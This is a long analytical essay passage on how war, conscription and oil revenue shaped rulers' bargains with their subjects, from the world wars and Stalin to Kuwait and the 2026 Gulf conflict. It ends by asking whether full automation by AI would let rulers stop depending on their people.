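Mass war had a clearer effect on taxes. *Taxing the Rich* (Scheve and Stasavage 2015) collects top income tax rates from twenty countries since 1800. Mobilizing for a mass war raised the top rate by 15 to 17 percentage points, while giving all men the vote did not raise it. In Britain, all taxes together took about 8 per cent of an income of £10,000 in 1913, 43 per cent in 1918 and 68 per cent in 1941. For an income of £100, the share was about 5 per cent in 1913, 10 per cent in 1918 and 19 per cent in 1941.

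Scheve and Stasavage think people accepted these taxes because it seemed fair to tax the rich when the state was conscripting the sons of the poor. In April 1917 Canada's finance minister rejected an income tax. In May the government announced conscription, and opponents demanded that it conscript wealth as well as lives. In July it introduced an income tax. Dorr and Shin (2020), in *War, inequality, and taxation*, add that the rich resist such taxes because they expect to lose property in a war, and that mass war raises their taxes only when they lack the resources to prevent it.

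It is uncertain whether soldiers had this leverage under governments that did not face elections. In one of Scheve and Stasavage's statistical models, mass war raised the top rate by about 24 points in countries with competitive elections and by about 1 point in others. In a second model, the increases were 16 and 11 points, too close to tell apart.

### Lasswell's garrison state

In January 1941 the American political scientist Harold Lasswell described a much darker future in *The Garrison State*. Bombers had put civilians in as much danger as soldiers, so he expected governments to organize the whole of society for war. Power would pass from businessmen, whose skill was bargaining, to "specialists on violence". They would compel everyone to work, hold down consumption to pay for weapons, replace elections with plebiscites and manage opinion through propaganda. They would also narrow the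 gap between rich and poor to keep up morale. Heavy taxes on the rich are therefore poor evidence that war makes people freer, since a garrison state would levy them too. Lasswell presented this future as a possibility that democrats might still prevent.

Stalin used the danger of foreign attack to justify rapid industrialisation. In February 1931 he told Soviet factory managers that Russia's enemies, from the Mongols to the Japanese, had beaten it because it was backward. He said the country was fifty or a hundred years behind the advanced countries and had ten years to catch up: "Either we do it, or we shall go under." Germany invaded in June 1941, ten years and four months later.

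To industrialize this fast, the state needed grain to feed its new workers and to sell abroad for machinery. In the late 1920s peasants still owned their harvests, and they sold less when the state offered too little for grain. A government that depended on their consent would have had to pay more. Stalin instead forced them into collective farms, where officials could take the grain directly, and deported about 1.8 million people as kulaks, or rich peasants, in 1930 and 1931. By most estimates, the famine that followed killed between 5.5 and 8 million people, including nearly 4 million in Ukraine and about 1.5 million in Kazakhstan. In January 1933 the government barred peasants from leaving Ukraine and the Kuban region in search of food.

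Foreign danger explains only part of this. It gave Stalin a good argument for coercion, but he went far beyond what defence required. When mass collectivization began in 1929, the Nazis were a minor party and nobody was about to invade. Some of his policies also weakened the country. Peasants slaughtered their animals rather than surrender them, or could not feed them. The number of horses fell by about half, and factories had to build tractors to replace them. The purges that began in 1937 killed three of the army's five marshals.

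### What the war economies extracted

The Soviet system could nevertheless devote an unusually large share of a poor country's output to war. The economic historian Mark Harrison compared the main powers in *The Economics of World War II* (1998).

| Military spending as a share of national income | 1940 | 1942 | 1943 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Soviet Union | 17% | 61% | 61% |
| Germany | 40% | 64% | 70% |
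| Britain | 44% | 52% | 55% |
| United States | 2% | 31% | 42% |

Collectivization had killed millions of Soviet peasants in peacetime, but it probably helped the state survive the German invasion by preventing the rest from withholding grain. Soviet income per head before the war was less than half of Germany's or Britain's, and output fell by about a third between 1940 and 1942 as the Germans overran the country's western regions. Poor countries usually break down under that kind of strain. In the First World War, Russian factories turned to making weapons, and peasants who could find little to buy kept their grain. Bread ran short in the cities, and protests over it in Petrograd helped start the revolution of February 1917. In 1942, by contrast, the collective farms had to deliver to the state before they fed their own members. Soldiers and munitions workers ate first, and villagers lived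 largely on what they could grow on small private plots.

Britain spent almost as large a share of its national income on the war as the Soviet Union did, although its people's representatives in Parliament could have voted against the taxes. It was also much richer, so its people could give up a great deal before they went hungry. Total war also pushed free states towards state control, at least for a time. The British government took the power to direct workers to particular jobs, rationed food and clothing, and conscripted unmarried women from December 1941.

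The United States spent the smallest share of its income on the war but contributed the most. Its economy was more than three times the size of Germany's, so 42 per cent of its income was nearly twice as much as 70 per cent of Germany's.

### Why the outcome proves so little

The Second World War is not a clear test of whether free or totalitarian states fight better, because both kinds were on the winning side. The Red Army did most of the fighting against Germany on land, and about 27 million Soviet people died. American and British aid supplied about a tenth of the resources available to the Soviet economy in 1943 and 1944. Nazi Germany and Japan, both dictatorships, lost to a coalition with far more people, oil and factories. If Germany had conquered the Soviet Union in 1941, historians might now blame the Soviet collapse on Stalin's terror.

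The case for free states is stronger if willing soldiers fight better than frightened ones. Onorato and colleagues found that democracies mobilized about 1.3 percentage points more of their populations than other great powers. The political scientists Dan Reiter and Allan Stam calculated in *Democracies at War* (2002) that democracies had won more than three quarters of their wars since 1815. They credited soldiers' initiative and the care with which elected leaders choose their wars. Critics reply that democracies have also tended to be richer and to have stronger allies.

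Evidence from within the Red Army avoids some of these problems. *Fighting for Tyranny* (Rozenas, Talibova and Zhukov 2024) uses more than 100 million Soviet personnel records to compare soldiers from places where Stalin's police had been more and less repressive before the war. Soldiers from the more repressed places were more likely to fight to the death and less likely to shirk, but they won fewer medals for bravery. Fear seems to have made soldiers more obedient but less willing to take initiative, and to have led to more deaths among them. It did keep men fighting, which Ticchi and Vindigni's model assumes a government can do only by rewarding them. Soviet tribunals sentenced more than 150,000 soldiers to death during the war, while the United States executed one man for desertion.

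A dictator can also have willing soldiers without granting them rights. Many Germans fought hard for Hitler because they believed in him, hated the enemy or feared what would follow defeat. He remembered the hunger and unrest of 1918 and wanted to keep Germans at home content, so his government fed them by starving occupied countries and put about 8 million foreign workers and prisoners to work, many of them as slaves. Ordinary Germans had some leverage over Hitler, but he satisfied them with food and labour taken from other people.

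### Who kept what they had gained

A wartime concession limits a ruler only if he still has to honour it in peacetime. During the war, Stalin reopened churches, and officials ignored peasants who enlarged their private plots at the expense of the collective farms. In September 1946, the government ordered the farms to take that land back. The millions of men who had served in the Red Army had no assembly, party or union through which to object. The Chinese Communists likewise gave many peasants land in the 1940s while recruiting them for the civil war, then collectivized it in the 1950s.

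In Britain, Parliament kept sitting throughout the war. Dissatisfied members helped bring down the prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, in May 1940, and voters removed Winston Churchill in July 1945, two months after victory in Europe. Soldiers already had a way to press their claims, and the new government used its majority to build a national health service. Institutions older than the war account for much of the difference. Such institutions protected some people poorly, however. The United States interned about 120,000 people of Japanese descent, most of them citizens, largely because it feared they would help a foreign enemy, as Philip III's advisers had feared the Moriscos would.

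Soldiers can sometimes bargain without an assembly if enough of them refuse at once. In the spring of 1917, after a disastrous offensive, men in about half of the French army's divisions refused to attack. The army executed a few dozen of them, but it gave the rest more leave and better food and stopped ordering hopeless assaults. In July 1942, by contrast, Stalin ordered his armies to place detachments behind unreliable units to shoot men who fled. French soldiers had newspapers, deputies and voting relatives behind them, so shooting them in large numbers would have been dangerous for the government. The effect of refusal is therefore hard to separate from the effect of existing institutions, since soldiers can refuse more safely where the state already has to answer for how it treats them.

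### Why the United States did not become a garrison state

The Cold War tested Lasswell's prediction over a longer period. In 1945 the United States had a huge army and arms industry, and by 1949 it faced a rival with nuclear weapons. In *In the Shadow of the Garrison State* (2000), the political scientist Aaron Friedberg asked why the United States did not become a garrison state. He found that officials repeatedly proposed stronger central control, but Congress, businesses and taxpayers kept cutting their proposals back. Congress rejected Truman's plan for every young man to undergo military training. Resistance to taxes limited military budgets, and the government bought most of its weapons from private companies instead of building them in its own arsenals or directing industry from Washington.

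Friedberg attributes this to a long-standing distrust of central power and to a constitution that gave opponents of that power many places to block it. The resulting limits also shaped strategy, because nuclear weapons and advanced technology were politically easier to sustain than an army large enough to match the Soviet one. He argues that this restraint helped the United States win by leaving the civilian economy free to grow and innovate. The Soviet Union kept a much larger share of its economy under military command, and by the 1980s it was struggling to keep up.

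The American case is an imperfect test because the country was rich and had an ocean on either side. The United States also acquired some of the features Lasswell feared, including a permanent arms industry, extensive secrecy and, until 1973, a draft in most years. But Congress could still refuse the president money and men, as the English Parliament had learned to do with the king in the 1690s.

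The draft brought one more extension of the vote. During the Vietnam War the government could conscript men at 18, but most of them could not vote until 21. A constitutional amendment lowered the voting age to 18 in 1971, before the war ended. The government stopped conscripting two years later and has since relied on volunteers and increasingly precise weapons, but 18-year-olds still have the vote.

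## Do rulers who live on oil bargain with their people when threatened?

A rentier state gets most of its income from a resource such as oil rather than from taxing its people's work. Aramco, Saudi Arabia's national oil company, employs about 75,000 people in a country of some 35 million, yet for decades oil has paid for most government spending. Such a ruler can lose the goodwill of most of his subjects without losing much revenue. Rentier states are therefore the closest existing test of how a state behaves when it doesn't need its people's work, as might happen if AI produced most of its wealth. If foreign threats make even these rulers grant rights, rivalry between states must restrain rulers through something besides their need for taxpayers.

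### No taxes, no bargain

The economist Hossein Mahdavy gave the term "rentier state" its modern meaning in a 1970 essay on Iran, using it for a state that receives large rents from foreign people, companies or governments. A rent is income beyond what it costs to produce something, so if a barrel of oil costs 10 dollars to pump and sells for 70, the other 60 are rent. In 1987 Hazem Beblawi added that the money goes straight to the state and that only a few people help to produce it, while everyone else distributes or spends it. Giacomo Luciani argued that a government that can live on oil will tax its people lightly or not at all, and that people who pay no tax are less likely to demand a say in how it spends its money.

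This is the bargaining argument in reverse. It claims that the ruler has no reason to ask for consent and that his subjects have less reason to demand it. The political scientist John Waterbury doubted the second claim. He found little evidence that taxation in the Middle East had ever led people to demand that rulers account for their spending. Heavy taxes had caused revolts, but not pressure for democracy. If he was right, low taxes can't explain why the region has so few strong parliaments.

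A ruler can also use oil money to keep people quiet by handing out jobs and subsidies, buying off or replacing independent associations, and paying for more police. But the ruler still depends on oil workers and soldiers. The shah of Iran spent much of his oil income on the army, but in late 1978 oil workers went on strike and cut output to a fraction of its normal level. Within months conscripts were deserting and the army had declared itself neutral.

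### Does oil make dictatorships last?

In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross tested the argument on 113 states between 1971 and 1997. He scored each government from 0 to 10 for democracy and compared the score with the country's fuel exports five years earlier, allowing for income, religion and past government. He estimated that a state as dependent on oil as Kuwait, where fuel exports equalled 46 per cent of national income, would score about 1.6 points lower than a similar state without oil. But he added in a footnote that oil had no significant effect when he compared each country only with itself at other times (a method called fixed effects).

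Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo based their 2011 objection on that kind of comparison. They argued that earlier studies could have cause and effect backwards, since a badly governed country may depend on oil because it has failed to develop anything else. Using data going back to 1800, they looked at 53 countries that relied on oil or minerals. Only eight tended to become less democratic as resource income rose, while 19 tended to become more democratic and 26 showed no clear pattern.

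Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and reached a different conclusion. They pointed out that many oil states had become slightly more democratic while countries without oil had become much more so, a difference that researchers cannot detect by studying resource-rich countries alone. Most of the two centuries of data also predated the oil age. No country produced even 100 dollars' worth of oil per person before 1918, and only four did in 1949. Foreign companies kept much of the profit until governments nationalized the industry in the 1970s. By one estimate, governments' share of the profits rose from 50 per cent in the early 1960s to 98 per cent by 1974.

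Between 1940 and 1980, countries with and without oil became democracies at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without oil became democracies more than twice as often as those producing at least $100 of oil per person, and five times as often as those producing at least $500. The size of the effect is less certain. An extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowered a country's democracy score over five years by 1 point out of 100 if the effect began in 1980, or by 4.7 points if it began in 1984. Andersen and Ross think both estimates are too low because the estimates include democracies, where other studies find that oil has no average effect.

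They also admit that they cannot prove nationalization was the cause. Another possible cause is the United States' commitment in January 1980 to defend the Persian Gulf, which gave some of the richest oil rulers a stronger protector at about the time their countries stopped keeping pace with the rest of the world. A method that removes only permanent differences between countries cannot rule this out.

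Latin America also doesn't fit the pattern. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* cites the political scientist Thad Dunning's finding that dictatorships there were more likely to become democracies if they had oil. Dunning argues that the rich fear democracy less when the state has oil, because poor voters can then get schools and pensions without taxing the rich. In Ticchi and Vindigni's model, the elite weighs what it would lose by granting the vote, and oil could reduce that loss.

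A 2019 study by the economist Traviss Cassidy better separates cause from effect. Cassidy predicted oil production from the location of sedimentary basins, the rock formations where oil can form, because governments do not choose where these basins are. He still found that oil held back democracy. Ross's own review of the research, *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (2013), also concluded that oil makes authoritarian governments last longer. Oil has therefore probably helped dictators stay in power since about 1980, at least outside Latin America. But these studies do not measure whether an oil-rich ruler concedes more to his people when a foreign enemy threatens him.

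### Threatened rulers without oil

In *Systemic Vulnerability and the Origins of Developmental States* (2005), the political scientists Richard Doner, Bryan Ritchie and Dan Slater asked why South Korea, Taiwan and Singapore built unusually capable governments while Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines and Thailand did not. They argued that the first three did so because their rulers faced a dangerous foreign enemy, a restless population and a shortage of easy revenue all at once.

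A ruler who faced only one of these pressures had easier options. If he had enemies but plenty of oil, he could buy weapons and subsidize food. If he was poor but safe, he could let living standards stagnate. A ruler who faced all three had to pay for an army and keep ordinary people content, and he could do both only if the economy produced more. That required good schools, competent officials and export industries. According to a summary by GSDRC, a research service for aid agencies, rulers who rarely faced foreign threats or shortages of revenue could neglect institutions beyond those needed to protect property and keep prices stable.

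Taiwan's government had just lost mainland China to a Communist army of peasants. In 1949 it limited farm rents to 37.5 per cent of the main crop, and in 1953 it made landlords sell land to their tenants. South Korea redistributed land after North Korea did. Singapore, which became independent in 1965 with almost no army, housed most of its people in public flats.

These bargains were broad, but they did not limit the rulers. Taiwan remained under martial law until 1987, and South Korea's generals jailed their critics. This fits Ticchi and Vindigni's prediction that rulers facing an extreme threat give their people welfare but not political power. Both countries became democracies starting in the late 1980s, when they still had the same enemies but many more of their people were educated and organized.

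Suppose that a ruler spends 60 in peacetime and a hostile neighbour forces him to spend 90. A king who collects 60 in taxes has to raise another 30 from his subjects, who can ask for something in return. An emir who receives 100 from oil can cover the increase without asking anyone. He runs short only if his spending exceeds 100 or the enemy takes his wells, and even then he may have savings, foreign lenders or a powerful ally.

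### Kuwait's parliament

Before oil, Kuwait lived on pearls and trade, and its merchants could leave. When its ruler, Mubarak, raised taxes around 1910, several leading pearl merchants moved to Bahrain, and he gave way to get them back. In 1938 the merchants won an elected council, but the ruler dissolved it within six months, after it tried to take control of the oil company's payments to him. Ross cites the political scientist Jill Crystal's finding that oil made the governments of Kuwait and Qatar less accountable to their merchants.

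The Iraqi threat then gave Kuwaitis a different kind of leverage. Within a week of Kuwait's independence from Britain in June 1961, Iraq claimed the whole country, and British troops landed to defend it. The emir soon called elections for an assembly to write a constitution, and a parliament with real powers first met in 1963. In *The Wages of Oil* (2014), the political scientist Michael Herb argues that the Iraqi threat largely explains why Kuwait's parliament became so much stronger than those of its neighbours.

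But danger did not always help parliament. In July 1986 a later emir suspended it during the war between Iran and Iraq, when Iran was attacking ships that traded with Kuwait. He still controlled his territory and his oil. In early 1990 large protests called for the return of parliament, and he responded with police and an assembly that had little power.

Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990, and the emir fled to Saudi Arabia. He had lost the oil wells but still had an income, because Kuwait had about $100 billion invested abroad. But he lacked proof that his people wanted him back. Iraq claimed it had come to help Kuwaitis overthrow him, and foreign governments were deciding whether to fight for his return. In October about 1,200 Kuwaitis, including opposition leaders, met in Jeddah. They declared their loyalty to the ruling family, and the crown prince promised to restore the constitution.

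The emir did bargain, but for loyalty rather than taxes. After an American-led coalition drove Iraq out in February 1991, he was slow to keep his promise. Kuwaitis who had stayed and resisted the occupation demanded elections, and American politicians pressed for them too. The government held elections in October 1992, and the opposition won most of the seats. Only about 81,000 men could vote, because the law excluded women, many naturalized citizens, and the foreigners who did most of the country's work.

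The restored parliament lasted more than 30 years, through several dissolutions and new elections. It continued after the threat that had brought it back ended in 2003, when the United States overthrew Saddam Hussein. In May 2024 a new emir, Mishal al-Ahmad, blamed parliament for years of deadlock, dissolved it and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years. With American troops in the country and large savings abroad, he did not need parliament to vote him money.

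### Iraq at war with Iran

During his war with Iran, from 1980 to 1988, Saddam had oil but badly needed soldiers, and Iraq's army grew from roughly 250,000 men to about a million. At first Saddam tried to keep civilians comfortable, and he often gave the families of dead soldiers a car, a plot of land and money. By 1982 fighting and a closed pipeline had cut oil exports from more than 3 million barrels a day to less than 1 million.

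At this point, when a medieval king might have called a parliament, Saddam borrowed tens of billions of dollars from Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and others, who feared Iran more than they feared him. He also extended conscription to older and younger men and had deserters executed. His dispute with Kuwait over its loans and oil production was one of his reasons for invading it in 1990.

Saddam did bargain with one group that could refuse him, the Kurds, whose parties had their own fighters in the northern mountains. In late 1983, with Iranian troops advancing there, he opened talks with one of these parties about self-government. The talks failed over the next year or so. In 1988, as the war turned in Iraq's favour, his forces destroyed thousands of Kurdish villages and killed at least 50,000 people, by Human Rights Watch's lower estimate. The war had given the Kurds leverage only until Saddam could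 spare the troops to attack them.

### Protectors, hired soldiers and conscripts

The smaller Gulf monarchies have relied mainly on foreign protection, first from Britain and then from the United States, which has a naval headquarters in Bahrain and a large air base in Qatar. A protector reduces both the danger from rivals and a ruler's need to win his own people's loyalty.

Some rulers have also hired soldiers and police from abroad. Bahrain's Sunni ruling family has long recruited Sunnis from countries such as Pakistan and Jordan into its security forces while keeping most of its Shia citizens out. When mass protests threatened the monarchy in 2011, Saudi and Emirati forces arrived to support it. The New York Times reported that year that the United Arab Emirates was forming a battalion of foreign troops, many of them Colombian, that might be used to put down revolts. Foreign recruits depend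 on the ruler for their pay and right to stay, and they have few ties to the people they police.

Several of these states have recently started to conscript their citizens. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Qatar Opens Military Enlistment to Residents Born in the Country* (2026) dates Qatar's compulsory service to 2014. The Emirates introduced it that year too, and Kuwait revived it in 2017. Ingesson and colleagues found that conscription made countries more likely to extend the vote, especially in wartime, but so far it has not had that effect in the Gulf. Qatar elected most of its advisory council for the first time in 2021, but abolished those elections in 2024 after a referendum. A ruler who can rely on American aircraft also has less need of conscripts.

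New taxes have not led to an elected assembly in Saudi Arabia either. The kingdom introduced a 5 per cent sales tax in 2018 and tripled it in 2020, when oil prices had collapsed. This supports Waterbury's doubt, although the tax still raises far less than oil does.

### What the 2026 war changed

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 tested these arrangements. Iran attacked Gulf states that had tried to stay out. The Week's *The Gulf after Iran-Israel conflict* (2026) takes these attacks as evidence that neutrality gives only limited protection. When Washington and Tehran reached a deal in June, *Analysis-Gulf recalibrates as Iran emerges intact from war* (Nakhoul, 2026) reported that Gulf governments had lost much of their confidence in American protection. If oil-rich rulers bargain with their people when their protector looks unreliable, some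 Gulf rulers should have offered concessions in 2026.

The threat produced a few concessions, mostly to people who could serve in the armed forces. In June, Qatar opened its military to foreigners born in the country and to children of Qatari mothers, who do not inherit their mothers' citizenship. According to Gulf News' *Qatar expands national service eligibility to expats*, recruits can earn up to 7,000 riyals (about 1,900 dollars) a month and serve for up to five years. Afterwards they get priority for permanent residency. That could be valuable to someone who might otherwise have to leave after losing a job, but it does not give them citizenship or a vote. *Gulf states want women in uniform* (Ben Ari, 2026) describes Gulf armies opening more posts to women, from officers to pilots, though some women may need their husband's approval.

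Rulers also became harsher. The Gulf Centre for Human Rights' *Exploiting the Wartime Context* (2026) covers eight countries in the region, including Bahrain, Kuwait, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the Emirates. It describes internet restrictions, prison sentences for commentary and satire about the war, and loss of nationality. The group set out to record repression, so its report would not show concessions. Mabon's *How the War With Iran Is Fueling a New Wave* (2026) finds that sectarian tensions have risen across the Gulf. Some rulers have long suspected Shia citizens of sympathy with Iran.

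Kuwait comes closest to repeating the conditions of 1990, because a foreign enemy again attacked it while its parliament was suspended. This time the emir narrowed political rights. In August 2026 a government decree, reported in Arab Times' *Naturalized Kuwaitis lose vote or poll run* (2026), took away naturalized citizens' right to vote and stand for election. The same changes widened the grounds for revoking citizenship, according to The National's *Kuwait approves citizenship law amendments stripping naturalised citizens of political rights* (2026).

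In September Kuwait's highest appeal court sent several former members of parliament to prison. The Gulf Centre for Human Rights' *Kuwait* (2026) lists sentences of up to three years for offences such as spreading false news and challenging the emir's powers. Some of the cases arose from posts criticizing compulsory fingerprinting, which began in 2023, so the crackdown was already under way when the war began, and the war did not stop it.

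Unlike in 1990, the emir has kept his country. He doesn't have to persuade foreign governments that Kuwaitis want him back, and his neighbours are sending help. Arab News' *Gulf states to base joint forces in Kuwait after Iranian attacks* (2026) reports that the Gulf states agreed to do so in November. As of December 2026, no Gulf ruler appears to have promised citizens a larger share in government. But it is early to judge, since Kuwait's 1992 election came 26 months after the 1990 invasion.

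Financial strain may put more pressure on these rulers than the attacks have. Chatham House's *The Iran war is squeezing the Gulf’s plans for life after oil* (2026) argues that the war is hastening the world's move to electricity and straining the financial reserves Gulf states had saved for life after oil. If the rulers eventually have to rely on their citizens' taxes, Luciani's argument implies that citizens should gain leverage, though the Saudi sales tax suggests that this may not happen quickly.

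### Norway and the missing cases

Norway shows that a state can live partly on oil and remain free. Fuel exports made up about 13 per cent of its economy in the mid-1990s, slightly more than Ross's figure for Iran in 1983. But Norway had a constitution from 1814 and all its men and women could vote by 1913, so when companies discovered its first large oilfield in 1969, an elected parliament decided who would own the oil and how to tax it. Since 2001 the government has aimed to spend only the expected return on its oil fund, at first about 4 per cent a year and now 3 per cent. Norwegians still pay high taxes, and the country, which borders Russia, can conscript both men and women.

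Norway's parliament could hold on to the oil money because it already controlled the government, whereas the Kuwaiti merchants' council of 1938 was only a few months old when it tried to do the same. But early institutions don't guarantee that democracy will survive. Venezuela held competitive elections for four decades while living on oil, then lost its democracy under Hugo Chávez and Nicolás Maduro.

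The choice of cases can mislead. Someone who studied only the Middle East would find oil and authoritarian rule together almost everywhere and could not separate the effects of oil from those of the region's history. Doner, Ritchie and Slater's seven countries exclude North Korea, which also had a powerful enemy and no oil but fed its army by controlling its people's work, food and movement. They also exclude South Vietnam, which faced threats from abroad and rebels at home until North Vietnam conquered it in 1975. South Vietnam may fit their argument about easy revenue, since American aid had paid for much of its government, but a study of states that survived would miss it.

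The small Gulf monarchies are also survivors. Britain protected Kuwait, Bahrain, Qatar and the sheikhdoms that became the Emirates while the founder of Saudi Arabia was conquering most of the rest of the peninsula. These states became rich and independent partly because Britain had already shielded them from their rivals. A small oil state with dangerous neighbours and no protector might have had to bargain with its people, or a neighbour might have annexed it. Hardly any such state has lasted long enough for us to tell which.

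## What would change if machines supplied the wealth and the soldiers?

Even the richest ruler of an oil state needs some people to pump the oil and fight for him, as the shah of Iran and Saddam Hussein found. Under full automation, which no state has reached, machines would do nearly all work and fighting better or more cheaply than people, so a ruler would no longer need people for either. Several writers on AI argue that rulers would then have little practical reason to treat their subjects well, and that rivalry between states would make matters worse.

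### The argument that people would lose their leverage

In The Intelligence Curse (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue that states and companies look after ordinary people because people bring in money and can threaten the position of those in charge. A state that taxes its people's work gains from building schools and running fair courts, but one that lived on the profits of AI would get nothing back from such spending and would probably stop. The name comes from the "resource curse", the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with more varied economies.

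The argument starts from a modern version of the fragmentation thesis. In *The Intelligence Curse*, the first essay in the series, Drago quotes Laine's view that since the industrial revolution, competition has largely pushed states towards good schools, efficient markets and enough freedom for science and the arts. Stalin's Soviet Union shows that this pressure was never reliable. But if Laine is even partly right, the pressure came from what industrial economies needed, and a different technology could reverse it.

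Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, reach a similar conclusion without assuming that anyone seizes power. They distinguish the control people exercise deliberately, for example by voting, from the influence they have because states can't run without them. They think this influence may matter more than deliberate control, and that we overlook it because people have always had it. Governments and companies would replace people wherever machines did better, and people would lose influence as a side effect.

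von Knebel (2026), in *Tearing at the Seams*, reviews theories of why elites ever agreed to share power. He finds three main reasons. Economic growth narrowed the gap between rich and poor, which made redistribution less frightening to the rich. States also needed mass armies, and employers needed educated workers. He concludes that large-scale automation threatens all three. Ben Garfinkel, one of the co-authors of *Anarchy as Architect*, had made an early version of this argument in his 2021 essay *Is Democracy a Fad?*

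In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), the economist Jean-Paul Carvalho argues that capable AI and humanoid robots would end the dependence of rich and poor on each other, because a country's output and military power would no longer depend on the size of its population. He treats the worst outcome as an unlikely catastrophe that still deserves study. He contrasts this with the milder forecast of Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, who in 2023 expected AI to lower many people's wages but not to end work. If they are right, most of what follows does not apply.

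### When a ruler can afford to lose people

Suppose a ruler is considering a wave of repression that would drive a fifth of his people abroad. The repression is worth 3 per cent of his revenue to him, because it would let him stop making concessions to his critics. If his people supply 90 per cent of his revenue, the exodus would cost him a fifth of that, or 18 per cent, so he refrains. If machines supply most of his revenue and people only 10 per cent, the same exodus would cost him 2 per cent, so he goes ahead. Repression benefits him whenever people supply less than 15 per cent of his revenue, because losing a fifth of that share would cost him less than the 3 per cent he gains.

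The threshold rises if repression becomes cheaper or leaving becomes harder. If AI surveillance made repression worth 6 per cent of revenue, the ruler would repress whenever people supplied less than 30 per cent of revenue. If repression were still worth 3 per cent but border guards let only a twentieth of the people escape, he would repress whenever they supplied less than 60 per cent. Rulers could therefore lose their reason for restraint long before machines did nearly all the work.

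The example also assumes that repression becomes more valuable as the state grows richer. Suppose people pay 90 in tax and machines bring in 10, and then machine income grows to 810. People now supply only 10 per cent of the state's 900 in revenue, but driving away a fifth of them still loses the ruler 18 in tax. If repression gains him a fixed 3, he would still refrain. If it gains him 3 per cent of total revenue, which is now 27, he would go ahead. The gain probably does grow with revenue, since a ruler with more to lose has more to fear from an opposition.

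The calculation leaves out much else. If the people who flee include the few engineers who keep the machines running, the ruler would lose far more than 2 per cent. He might also be restrained by his conscience, an election or the fear that exiles will strengthen a rival.

But a rival state would have to want the emigrants, and even Frederick William soon turned unskilled Huguenots away. Suppose a newcomer pays 10,000 a year in tax and uses 7,000 worth of public services, so the host gains 3,000. If machines cut his earnings so that he pays only 1,000, the host loses 6,000 a year. Full automation would thus make exit a weaker restraint on rulers, because the old ruler would not mind losing people and the new one would have no economic reason to take them. A state might still admit refugees out of sympathy or to embarrass an enemy.

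Owners of capital would keep more of their power to leave. Data centres and chip factories are hard to move, but their owners can choose where to build the next ones, and Carvalho points out that an AI company can sell its services anywhere in the world. Rulers would probably compete for such companies as they once competed for merchants. Von Knebel notes that movable capital helped democracy in the past, because the rich could accept a wide electorate if they knew it could not tax them too heavily. Most people could accept that limit on taxes when they lived on wages. If they lived on taxes from machines, an owner's threat to build elsewhere would limit nearly everyone's income.

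### What people could still withhold

A strike works because the employer can't replace the strikers quickly or cheaply. Under full automation, the employer could replace them with machines, or would already have done so. Refusing to pay tax would also become less effective, since people without earnings owe little tax.

A government could tax the machines and give everyone an income, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that this would make people depend on the state, whereas a state that lives on its people's taxes depends on their cooperation. The government could, for example, threaten to cut off anyone who joined a protest. So a basic income might solve poverty but give the government more power over its people.

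A ruler also depends on soldiers and police. Kulveit and colleagues describe two ways this dependence restrains a government. The government can't do too much harm to the families and towns its soldiers come from, and the soldiers may refuse orders, as the French mutineers of 1917 did. Obedient machines would remove both restraints. AI might also let the police identify the organizers of a protest before it began.

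How much people would lose from automated policing depends on how far fear of revolt produced democracy. Von Knebel doubts that it was the main cause. He notes that countries with heavily armed citizens are not noticeably more democratic. Libyans had 15.5 guns for every 100 people in 2007, yet the rebels of 2011 needed NATO's air power to defeat Muammar Gaddafi. But he studied only transitions that rulers started or assisted, and leaving out revolutions makes revolt look less important than it may have been. If Przeworski, Aidt and Jensen are right that unrest helped to win the vote, people would lose more from automated policing than von Knebel's review implies.

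Rebels might get machines too. Von Knebel cites a prediction that fully autonomous weapons will be widely available outside governments within two decades. Rulers might then have to appease their people again, but criminals and terrorists would have the same weapons.

*Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* (2026), an online essay, suggests that robot soldiers may follow orders that human soldiers would refuse. Its readers disagreed about whether robots could hold a country down. One objected that no number of robots could secure a mine among truly hostile people unless the ruler was willing to kill or expel them all, because insurgents could always make the mine useless to him. He would therefore still need most people to accept his rule. Another reader replied that the dispute was precisely about whether a ruler would be willing to do this. The objection is strong as long as the ruler needs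 farms, offices and shops to keep working around the mine, because killing or expelling the inhabitants would destroy what he wants. It is weaker under full automation, when he might need only the mine.

The few people who control AI companies would gain bargaining power. Carvalho warns that these companies could cut off services a whole country can't run without, much as strikers can shut down a factory. Bates and Lien's reasoning implies that a ruler who depended on AI would have to consult the companies that supplied it. They might even win courts and a council to protect their property from him. Such a government would be limited, but it would protect at most about as large a share of the population as the merchant oligarchies of medieval Italy did.

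### How competition could become the danger

A government could in principle protect its people's position by keeping the machines out. Rulers have often blocked inventions that threatened established trades. Rivalry between states makes this harder, according to the best long-run evidence, *Technological Change and the International System* (Milner and Solstad 2021). Milner and Solstad measured how quickly nearly 160 countries took up twenty technologies, such as railways, telephones and tractors, between 1820 and 2008. They also measured how concentrated power was among states each year, using each state's share of the world's population, soldiers, military spending, steel and energy use.

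Countries adopted technology faster when power was more dispersed among states. With power at its average concentration, use of a new technology per person grew by 4.26 per cent a year. When concentration was one standard deviation lower, it grew by 5.6 per cent, nearly a third faster. Milner and Solstad argue that this is because companies threatened by an invention lobby against it, and a government gives in more readily when it feels safe from other states.

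Sweden's railways illustrate this. For more than 25 years its parliament had rejected proposals to pay for them, but soon after the Crimean War began in October 1853, it agreed to large public investments. One supporter, Johan August Gripenstedt, compared railways to fortifications. By the early 1870s the state was spending almost 15 per cent of its revenue on building them, although large landowners still objected because they feared industry would weaken their political position.

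This is a correlation, and Milner and Solstad accept that cause and effect are hard to separate over two centuries. Changes in the concentration of power helped predict later changes in adoption, but not the reverse. When they left out televisions and cash machines, which are of little use against an enemy, the relationship became about 20 per cent stronger, as their explanation predicts. However, most of the technologies they studied needed people to run them. Workers who feared full automation would have a stronger reason to resist than Sweden's landowners did, and in a democracy they would have far more votes.

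If the finding carries over to AI, dispersed power would give people more states to flee to, but it would also hasten the arrival of machines that make those states less willing to take them in. A few dominant powers might find it easier to cooperate in slowing a technology. Milner and Solstad give the example of the United States and the Soviet Union, which worked together to limit the spread of nuclear technology.

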